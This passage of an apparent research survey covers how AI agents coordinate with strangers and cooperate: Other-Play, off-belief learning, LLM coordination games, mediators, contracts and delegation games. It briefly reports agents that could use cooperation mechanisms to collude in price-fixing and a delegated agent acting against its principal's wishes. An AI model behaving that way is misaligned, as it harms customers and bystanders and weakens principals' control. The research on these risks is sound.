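A large group of strangers should therefore accept even a very poor option if everyone can recognise it. Two agents do better choosing the distinctive lever if it pays more than 0.11, but ten agents would do better choosing it even if it paid only a millionth.

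### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called Other-Play. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected score, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play looks for

π* = arg max over π of E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1. Φ is the set of all such relabellings, and E averages over them with equal weight. Other-Play looks for the strategies that score best when the partner's labels are randomly shuffled.

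In the lever game, the strategy "pull lever 3" scores 1/9, because the shuffle is equally likely to send the partner to any of the nine levers that pay 1. The strategy "pull the 0.9 lever" scores 0.9, because no other lever pays the same, so the shuffle leaves it in place. If two levers paid 0.9 and eight paid 1, the method would choose at random between the two 0.9 levers, which would average 0.45, compared with 0.125 for choosing at random among the other eight.

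The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable in the same way. During training, each agent sees the colours in its own random permutation, so a code that depends on blue stops working when the partner sees those cards as red. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no change in self-play. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether each card was safe to play or discard, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 on its own and to 22.07 when combined with Other-Play.

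Shuffling the colours doesn't eliminate every private code. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule works the same way however the colours are shuffled, but an unfamiliar partner still wouldn't understand it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. With the best available self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 percent of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents poorly predicted its score with people.

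### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by several of the same researchers, instead controls what an agent reads into its partner's actions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe the procedure, which in Hanabi works roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a base policy, usually one that acts at random.
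2. A model learns to estimate the hidden cards on the assumption that every past action came from the base policy.
3. The agent learns which moves would do best if its cards were ones drawn from that model's estimates.
4. The resulting agent is level 1. To produce level 2, the developer repeats the procedure with level 1 as the base policy, and so on.

A level 1 agent assumes that its partner acts at random and gives hints for no reason, so it learns from a hint about blue cards only which of its cards are blue. A level 2 agent assumes that a level 1 agent gave the hint, so it can also infer the reason for it. Independent developers who start from the same base and stop at the same level should end up with compatible agents. *Off-Belief Learning* reports self-play scores similar to those of Other-Play and significantly higher cross-play scores. When paired with a program that imitates human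 players, its level 1 agent also played better than any earlier method.

Trained agents have since improved further. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the best current methods score above 24 points with unfamiliar partners, while experienced human players score 20 or more. Little of the original gap remains for agents trained specifically to play Hanabi with others trained the same way.

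A drop in the cross-play score shows that agents relied on a convention but doesn't identify it. Fukushima and Puphal measure conventions more directly. For each card played, they calculate the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtract the actual failure rate. If 40 percent of plays should fail based on literal information but only 15 percent do, the "convention gap" is 25 percentage points.

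The gap was 1.57 points for level 1 agents and rose with each level to 21.68 at level 5. In 425 human games from an online Hanabi platform, the gap was 26.16, and a second collection of 1,858 games gave a similar figure. The people in the first collection had a larger gap than the level 5 agent but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points to its 24.16. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the figures describe trained enthusiasts rather than people in general. A positive gap can also arise simply because partners tend to give hints about cards that are safe to play.

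Most of the difference between people and level 5 agents came from a few rare situations, mainly ones where a hint about one card led the partner to play another. The gap was 61.3 points when people played a card after a colour hint about a different card, compared with 13.7 for level 5 agents. No level of off-belief learning came close to the human figure. An agent that coordinates perfectly with agents like itself could therefore miss much of what an experienced human partner means.

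Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays that depended on particular conventions. Blocking one kind lowered the agents' scores only slightly, because the same information reached the partner in other ways. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, although the losses from blocking each kind alone added up to only 0.77. Developers probably can't rid an agent of private conventions by removing them one at a time.

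### Practice with many kinds of partner

A more obvious approach is to train an agent with varied partners, so that it can't depend on the habits of any one of them. Hu and colleagues tried this before settling on Other-Play, and got poor cross-play scores in Hanabi. They point out that it is bound to fail in the lever game, because if each practice partner has settled on a different lever that pays 1, the best reply is still to choose one of the nine levers that pay 1, and nothing in the training leads the agent to the 0.9 lever. Researchers have nevertheless kept developing the idea. Fukushima and Puphal mention work on training partners with deliberately diverse strategies, and work in the cooking game Overcooked that replaces data on human play with a population of artificial partners.

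Ad hoc teamwork is an older research programme with a similar aim. Researchers usually try to design one agent that can join an existing team, such as a robot that joins other robots to play football. The agent can't assume that its teammates prepared for strangers, so it tries to learn their habits as it plays and adapt to them. In zero-shot coordination, by contrast, every agent has trained to meet strangers, and none can adjust its strategy afterwards.

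Treutlein and colleagues note that this difference reverses the right answer in the lever game:

| | Partner trained by self-play | Partner trained by Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose at random among the nine** | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Choose the 0.9 lever** | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that doesn't know which kind of partner it will meet should choose the 0.9 lever if the chance of an Other-Play partner is above about 11 percent. That threshold is low, but the agent still has to know something about how other developers train their agents. The lever game also can't test the strengths of ad hoc teamwork, because it ends after one move. In a game with many rounds, an agent that adapts could learn which lever its partner chooses and match it.

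### Agreeing on how to train

Hu and colleagues offered a proof that Other-Play is the best learning rule for independent developers to share. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof wrongly assumes that only one strategy maximises the Other-Play objective. There can be several, and they may be incompatible.

They demonstrate this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. The players get 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again equally well by both repeating their choice or both switching.

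- If both agents follow "repeat", they average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. They match by luck half the time and then match again for certain, and otherwise they choose at random again.
- If both follow "switch", they also average 0.5.
- If one follows "repeat" and the other "switch", every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and they average −0.5.

When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game with Other-Play, the agents learned the two strategies about equally often. If a group of developers all used Other-Play, their agents would therefore average about 0 in cross-play, no better than agents that chose at random in both rounds.

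Treutlein and colleagues then fixed the method by adding a tie-breaking rule. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to every possible course of the game. Each developer trains up to 32 candidate agents and keeps the one with the highest average number. If all the developers use the same network, they tend to pick compatible agents, and cross-play scores come close to the best possible.

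They consider this solution unsatisfactory, even though they prove it is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had set it up. The network's numbers are arbitrary, so the developers have in effect agreed on a convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Part of the coordination problem has moved from the agents to their developers, who could have agreed on "repeat" instead of a random network.

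One reply is that developers could agree on one training method and one tie-breaking rule for all games, instead of a separate convention for every game their agents might play, including games nobody has thought of yet. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this could work if a central authority recommended the rule. They also suggest that developers may share natural biases, such as a preference for simplicity, which would favour "repeat" over "switch" without any agreement.

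They propose redefining the problem so that developers may share high-level ideas about training but not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. The objection therefore limits what the view can claim. Training can greatly reduce how much developers have to agree on beforehand, but in some games they must still agree on something.

Almost all of this evidence also comes from pairs. Hu and colleagues write their objective for two players, and although Treutlein and colleagues define the problem for any number of agents, their experiments use two. Agents that coordinate well in pairs can still do badly in larger groups. Suppose 90 percent of developers' agents follow one convention and 10 percent follow another. Two agents chosen at random will follow the same convention 82 percent of the time, but ten will all follow the same one only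 about 35 percent of the time.

### Language models as strangers

The Hanabi agents played huge numbers of practice games, whereas a language model usually gets a new task as a written description and has to act at once. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, point out that such agents can't use Other-Play at that stage, because it is a training method. However, language models can draw on the meanings of words, a cue that the unlabelled levers were designed to exclude.

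Hayler and colleagues tested how models handle this, using small two-player games that each isolate one difficulty. Some agents chose one action at a time. Others wrote a program in advance that could play both roles, and its part for one role was then paired with another agent's part for the other role. The researchers explained cross-play to every agent and told it to aim for a high cross-play score.

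In their main example, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without affecting the payoff, or she can remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the payoff by 5. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. Using the light is better only if Bob is more than 75 percent likely to read it as Alice intended, and the rules don't say which animal the light stands for.

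Most of the models risked using the light anyway. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro chose "on means cat" as the usual code, despite noting that there was no inherent reason to prefer either one. As Bob, GPT-5.2 took "on means dog" to be the natural convention. Some models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on whichever animal they saw, which conveyed nothing. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall.

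More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its trials at low reasoning effort, 13 percent at medium and 74 percent at high. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 6 and 11 percent, although the older GPT-5.2 had removed it about 75 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice. Some of the newest models therefore do well at this, but a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how it will act with an unfamiliar partner.

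### Telling agents that their partner is a copy

Hayler and colleagues also told models that they were playing with an identical instance of themselves. A model with a settled idea of the natural code could then use the light safely and collect 10. The models lacked such an idea but acted as if they had one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 percent of trials and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time when they saw a dog, now did so only about half the time.

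Yuan and colleagues cite this as a case where agents know that their partner is a copy and still don't settle on a convention. That is fair except for Gemini 3 Pro, which coordinated well with itself in the original game by consistently using "on means cat", without any mention of a copy.

The result weakens the argument from similarity in practice. One copy's prompt describes Alice's situation and the other's describes Bob's, so identical code doesn't guarantee that their answers fit together. Telling the models about the copy made coordination worse because it gave them a reason to rely on a shared convention when they had none.

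### Programs in cross-play

The agents that wrote programs showed the same gap between self-play and cross-play as the early Hanabi agents. The following averages cover Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The averages for the permuted levers are calculated from the models' separate scores.

| Game | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models | Guaranteed by playing safe |
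|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Similar signalling game, ten rounds | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
| Small card game with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Permuted levers, ten rounds | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 | – |

Alphabetical order explains much of the pattern. In the card game, the models independently paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and this earned them more than the safe option would have. The same habit failed with the cat and the dog because programs often matched "cat", the first animal, with whichever state of the light they put first, and they ordered the states differently. Some put "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat, but many treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so a translated description could reverse the code.

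In the permuted lever game, each player sees five levers in a private random order that stays fixed for ten rounds, so the levers' numbering doesn't help players coordinate. They earn 1 point whenever they choose the same lever. Players who choose at random until they match and then repeat that choice would average about 6.4 points over the ten rounds. Choosing one action at a time, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24, so both were reasonably competent.

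The programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 2.27 when paired with themselves, but 9.18 when paired with another program by the same model. Simple habits would produce almost exactly these scores. If both players stay after a mismatch, or each moves to the lever the other has just pulled, they never match if they mismatch in the first round, and they average 2. If one stays and the other moves, they match from the second round onwards and average 9.2. The programs may therefore have had no way to decide which player should move, a problem that copies also face when they have to divide up work.

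### Shared meanings

Words helped most in a game called hint-guess. The guesser must pick a target card that only the hinter knows, and the hinter can communicate only by showing one of their own cards. Suppose the guesser holds a red square and a blue circle, and the target is the blue circle. The hinter holds a red square and a green triangle. Showing the red square would point to the wrong card, so the hinter shows the triangle. The guesser can then work out that the target is the circle, because the hinter would have shown the red square if that were the target.

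Agents that chose one action at a time matched human players on this game and used the same strategies, even when their partner was a different model. This is some evidence that different models share focal points, as Schelling's respondents did. Agents that wrote programs did badly because they relied on sorting and position instead of what the cards had in common.

Agents can also differ over whether to follow a meaningful cue or a higher payoff. In another game, one lever paid 1.01 and a big red arrow pointed to another. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if every agent had followed it. Without the arrow, only the 1.01 lever would have stood out.

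Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can adjust a focal point to what their partner knows. Two players each have a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four. One word fits each profession, one fits both loosely, and one is a common word that fits neither. A surgeon and a tailor might see "scalpel", "fabric", "needle" and "water". The researchers varied what the players knew about each other:

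- If both know both professions, they should choose the word that fits both.
- If only the surgeon knows both, they should choose "fabric", since the tailor has no way of knowing that "scalpel" or "needle" would mean anything to the surgeon.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose the unrelated word.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew both professions. When only one player knew, most of the other models chose it in about 20 to 30 percent of games. They often failed because the informed player ignored the other's lack of knowledge. When neither player knew, nearly every model failed unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

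Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because the researchers had used the same model to write the word lists, which could have made the intended associations unusually easy for it to recognise. Most of the other models were small, with between 1 and 31 billion parameters, so the test reveals little about how other leading models would do. When models made errors, they often treated private information as if both players had it, much as the models in the cat-and-dog game treated their own code as the natural one.

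### Shared principles in place of shared training

Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers could give all agents the same short text about how to treat strangers. Their version instructs an agent to check whether its plan relies on a code or division of roles that it could just as well reverse, and to avoid the plan if so. With this text in the prompt, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in the cat-and-dog game in all 16 combinations of roles. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games had not been enough.

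The text has the same role that Other-Play had in training, and Treutlein and colleagues' objection applies to it too, since independent developers have to adopt the same principles. This seems a modest requirement, because the text is short and doesn't depend on the game.

The text can also make agents too cautious. In the ten-round signalling game, players have time to establish a code by trial and error. Without the text, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71. With it, copies of both models took the safe option in every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues prefer this failure to relying on codes that a partner may not share.

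Caution did not help when agents had to cross a fragile bridge that collapses if two of them stay on it together for too long. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed to cross in time in 14 percent of games without the text and 30 percent with it, because each waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for better wording, and it found a shorter principle, which was to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. Neither text contains a rule for who should cross first.

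## The view that rules and roles must be supplied from outside

The agents that kept waiting for each other at the fragile bridge could have crossed in time if someone had numbered them and told them to cross in that order. A third view holds that large groups of agents normally need such help. A shared goal doesn't settle which of two similar agents goes first, and better training doesn't stop an agent from defecting when defecting benefits its principal. Groups therefore need roles, rules, records and means of enforcement that don't depend on any one agent's goodwill. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* notes that people rely on social norms, laws and formal institutions to limit failures of cooperation, and that AI agents mostly have no equivalent yet.

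In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde considers a platform where agents from many companies trade and share resources. The platform's designers can't rewrite the agents' goals, but they can change the conditions under which the agents interact. He expects changing those conditions to be more reliable than instructing agents to be considerate, because some principals will leave the instruction out and competition may favour agents that ignore it.

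### Signals and assigned roles

An institution's job depends on the game. Suppose two agents must check two files, and they each get a payoff of 1 if they take different files and 0 if they take the same one. Like the agents that lost their connection, they succeed at most half the time if they use the same rule. Suppose a server then tosses a coin and shows both agents the result. On heads, Agent 1 should take file A and Agent 2 file B, and on tails they should swap.

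1. If the coin shows heads, Agent 1 expects Agent 2 to take file B.
2. Agent 1 then gets 1 by taking file A and 0 by taking file B, so it takes file A.
3. The same reasoning applies to Agent 2, and to both agents on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and they succeed every time.

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a device that picks a combination of actions at random and suggests to each player its own part. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the idea to an article Aumann published in 1974.

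A permanent rule that Agent 1 takes file A would work as well as the coin. Either way, the agents need to know which of them is Agent 1. The coin becomes useful when they prefer different outcomes. Suppose file A earns 2 points for the agent that checks it, file B earns 1, and each agent counts only its own points. If both choose the same file, both still get 0. A permanent rule would always favour one agent, whereas the coin gives each an average of 1.5 points. If they had no signal and chose independently by the same rule, the only equilibrium would be for each to choose file A two-thirds of the time, for an average of 0.67 points.

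Private signals can achieve more than public ones. In an example from Aumann, retold here with AI agents, two agents share a server and each runs a light or a heavy job:

| | Other runs light job | Other runs heavy job |
|---|---|---|
| **Run light job** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Run heavy job** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A device chooses with equal probability between "both light", "only Agent 1 heavy" and "only Agent 2 heavy", and sends each agent only its own part. An agent that receives "heavy" knows the other received "light", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent that receives "light" thinks the other is equally likely to run either job, so it averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. If a public coin flip decided who runs the heavy job, each would average 4.5. Independent choices would give each at most 4.67 if both are to do equally well.

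Each agent's signal must be kept secret from the other, because an agent that knew both had received "light" would switch to the heavy job. A signal can help agents whose interests partly conflict, but for the same reason it can't get them to run light jobs every time, even though that would give them 6 each.

Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why. AI agents can learn during training to use signals. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sends a common signal to agents that train together and adds a term to the training objective that encourages them to use it to coordinate.

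### Why a signal can't solve a prisoner's dilemma

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use this version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2. An agent that follows the suggestion "cooperate" therefore ends up 1 point worse off than if it had defected, whatever the other agent does and however the device chooses its suggestions. Tewolde and colleagues note that having one player publicly commit to a strategy before the other moves doesn't help either.

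Letting the device decide for the agents isn't enough to sustain cooperation either. Forges and Ray describe a version in which each player can commit in advance to whatever the device selects, which can sustain outcomes in some games that advice alone can't. But if the device cooperates on behalf of every agent that commits, an agent that stays out can defect against a partner whose cooperation is already fixed and get a payoff of 3. To sustain cooperation, an institution has to make defecting less profitable.

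### Four ways to change the incentives

One way is to have the same two agents meet repeatedly. Suppose each round has an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and each agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect 10 points, from an average of five rounds at 2 points each. An agent that defects in the first round can expect only 7, from 3 points in that round and 1 in each of an average of four more. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent.

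A reputation system can have the same effect when agents change partners every round. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, but later partners can see the defector's record and refuse to cooperate. The records can be hard to interpret, because an agent that defected last week may have exploited a cooperator or punished a cheat. If later partners refuse to cooperate in both cases, an agent that punishes a cheat loses their cooperation. Under a rule called "standing", every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner who is in good standing. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know about its partner's past partners, their past partners, and so on.

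A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it. The mediator publishes in advance a policy of cooperating for both agents if both delegate, and defecting for the one that delegates if only one does. An agent whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner acts alone, delegating is equivalent to defecting, so an agent never does worse by delegating than by defecting itself. Delegating resembles running CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, except that the agents can run completely different programs as long as they trust the mediator.

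A binding contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents accept a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 point whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 1 would make it the better choice. Someone must enforce the contract, and the agents need something of value to transfer. How they agree to the contract also matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them unilaterally. Later proposals therefore have players accept a contract before it takes effect.

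Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. But everyone defecting and rejecting any contract also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what agents will do.

### The four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues had language models make more than 50,000 decisions across five games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models because they ran it with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every other model.

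Four of the five games were social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who can share the returns or keep them. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. The fifth game was a stag hunt.

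The models received up to three rounds of history in the repetition and reputation setups. One version of the reputation system showed only a partner's own record, and another also showed the records of that partner's past partners. In the mediator and contract setups, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design applied.

In the table below, a social dilemma score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual dilemmas are calculated from the paper's average payoffs. The stag hunt column shows points, and successful cooperation earns 5.

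| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average of the four | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 4.89 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 4.96 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 4.79 |
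| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 4.71 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 4.33 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time in the dilemmas. Contracts had the highest average, but much of their lead came from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediators were nearly tied, with repetition close behind. Repetition did best in the trust game.

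The ranking of the mechanisms reversed in the stag hunt, where reputation did best and contracts did worst. Each player in a stag hunt needs only some assurance that the other will cooperate, which a good record can provide. Contracts didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o or Qwen, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. These results support the idea that an institution has to fit the game.

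Reputation had several problems in the dilemmas. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected between 50 and 100 percent of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. More information seemed to lower payoffs, since shortening the fuller history from three rounds to two in the prisoner's dilemma raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms.

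Mediators often failed because weaker models didn't use them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best option and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Some of the proposed designs were also faulty. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and the rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two dilemmas.

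Contracts could also make individual agents worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. These averages varied widely between runs, but they show that a contract can raise the group's total while moving points from generous agents to others.

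Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts to almost exactly 1. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation. Contracts' lead over repetition therefore depended largely on how many weak models there were. Once those became rare, repetition worked almost as well, and it requires no trusted third party or enforceable contract.

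The ranking may not hold in general. Tewolde stresses that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might have done better if the agents had been able to agree on a norm for judging records. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that language models in such experiments were probably trained on texts about the classic games, and that a change in framing can alter their choices even when the payoffs stay the same. The study's groups also had only two or three players, and punishing one defector without hurting everyone else is harder in a larger group.

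Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. In the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers charge the highest price, which their customers might regard as price-fixing. Tewolde accepts that mechanisms like these could help agents collude, and argues that evaluators should ask who benefits and who is harmed.

### Orchestrators, teams and shared stores

Agents that one firm puts on a single project usually need roles more than penalties. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes several ways to organise them. Four of these apply to groups that divide up work:

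| Design | How agents get work | How information travels |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and subagents | A lead agent gives each subagent one limited task | Through the lead agent |
| Agent team | Long-lived workers claim tasks from a shared queue | Mainly between workers and a coordinator |
| Message bus | A router sends each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic | Through the router |
| Shared state | Agents choose work after reading a common store | Directly through the store |

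An orchestrator works much like the device in a correlated equilibrium, because it gives each agent its part of a joint plan. Neither one changes the agents' payoffs, so an orchestrator suits agents that already want the project to succeed.

Anthropic recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator, because it handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead. Its main weakness is that everything passes through one agent. In Anthropic's example of several subagents reviewing the same code, the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system. The architecture subagent may need that information, but will get it only if the orchestrator recognises the connection. Important details are often lost after several such handoffs.

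This bottleneck gets worse as the group grows. If 100 subagents each return a 2,000-token report, the orchestrator has 200,000 tokens to read. Shorter reports reduce the load but leave out more of what only the subagent knows, and the orchestrator can't ask about a fact it has no reason to suspect. A central coordinator is also a single point of failure, and Anthropic warns that the whole system stops if the coordinator does.

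In an agent team, workers build up knowledge of their own part of a project instead of starting over with each task. But they can't easily share what they find, so two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file. A message bus lets developers add new kinds of agent without changing the existing connections, but if the router misdirects an event, the work may not happen, with no error to alert anyone.

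A shared-state design has no central agent. Every agent sees new findings immediately, and if one agent stops, the others can continue. But two agents may follow the same lead, or get stuck in a loop, each responding to the other's latest note. Anthropic says that locks and version control can deal with duplicate work and conflicting edits, but that loops need an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings. So even a design without a coordinator needs some rules from its developer.

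### Structure that agents create for themselves

Epoch AI's prediction that trained agents will replace hand-written roles with better ones of their own also conflicts with this view. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested how much structure agents need in an experiment with 25,000 tasks, eight models, eight ways of organising the work and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Agents did best when they acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles. This arrangement outperformed central coordination by 14 percent and full autonomy by 44 percent. The agents invented thousands of roles, sometimes chose to sit out a task, and formed hierarchies without being told to.

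Both sides can find support in this result. Agents that chose their own roles did better than agents under a central coordinator, as Epoch AI would predict. But they did much worse without the fixed order, which came from outside. An order is a very small institution, but it provides the symmetry breaking that agents at the bridge lacked, because an agent that can see what earlier ones chose can pick a role that nobody has taken.

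The right amount of structure also depends on the model's ability. Dochkina found that models below a certain level of ability did better with rigid structure than with autonomy. This fits the expectation that developers will be able to remove rules as models improve, but it doesn't show that they could ever remove all of them.

Self-organisation is harder in social dilemmas because agents must also make their agreements hold. The agents in *CoopEval* designed their own mediators and contracts, and often one good proposal was enough for the whole group. Two things still came from outside: a vote to choose between proposals and a guarantee that the winning design would apply. Tewolde and colleagues kept the vote because agents facing several similar proposals at once would have a severe coordination problem in choosing the same one.

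Repetition doesn't need that guarantee, since the agents themselves can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate later. But they must recognise the defector when they meet it again. Software agents can be easy to copy, rename and restart, so even repetition may depend on a platform that gives each agent a lasting identity.

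## Whether AI agents from different owners share a payoff

Contracts and penalties are remedies for conflict, so agents that share a payoff have little use for them. Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know whether the agents share a payoff. A firm that runs all the agents on one project largely determines this when it chooses what to reward. It is much less clear when the agents belong to different people. Copies of one well-trained model might treat each other as colleagues whoever they work for, or each copy might take its own user's side, which would make social dilemmas common.

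### How copies of one model come to want different things

Developers train assistants largely to do what their user asks. All copies of a model share the same weights, so the prompt has to specify who each copy's user is. If two people each tell a copy to "finish my job by morning" on a computer cluster that can finish only one job tonight, the copies' goals conflict, like those of the bargaining copies that each tried to get the best price for "your client". Conitzer and Oesterheld expect such situations to arise because different people can run copies, or near-copies, of the same software agent on their own behalf.

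The weights, which are the same in every copy, also contain whatever the model has learned about fairness and harm to bystanders. A copy may therefore place some value on another person's job even though its prompt never mentions that person, and even a small value can be enough to change its choice. In the pool of 100 agents, an agent that contributes gives up 0.9 units and brings the others 9.9, so it will contribute if it values a unit for another household at more than one eleventh of a unit for its own. Agents from different owners can thus share a payoff to some degree, and the dispute is about how much.

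### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes how faithfully an agent serves its principal from how well it cooperates with other agents. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of actions has two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents pursue and one for what their principals want.

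In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The cars' objectives are speed and comfort, while the passengers have their own preferences.

| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
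| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. If Car 1 had taken the beachfront road, the passengers would have got 4 and 6. This is a failure of control, because Car 1 takes the motorway even though its passenger would never do worse on the beachfront road. It would have been a failure of cooperation if the cars had pursued their passengers' wishes and still ended up in the same traffic jam.

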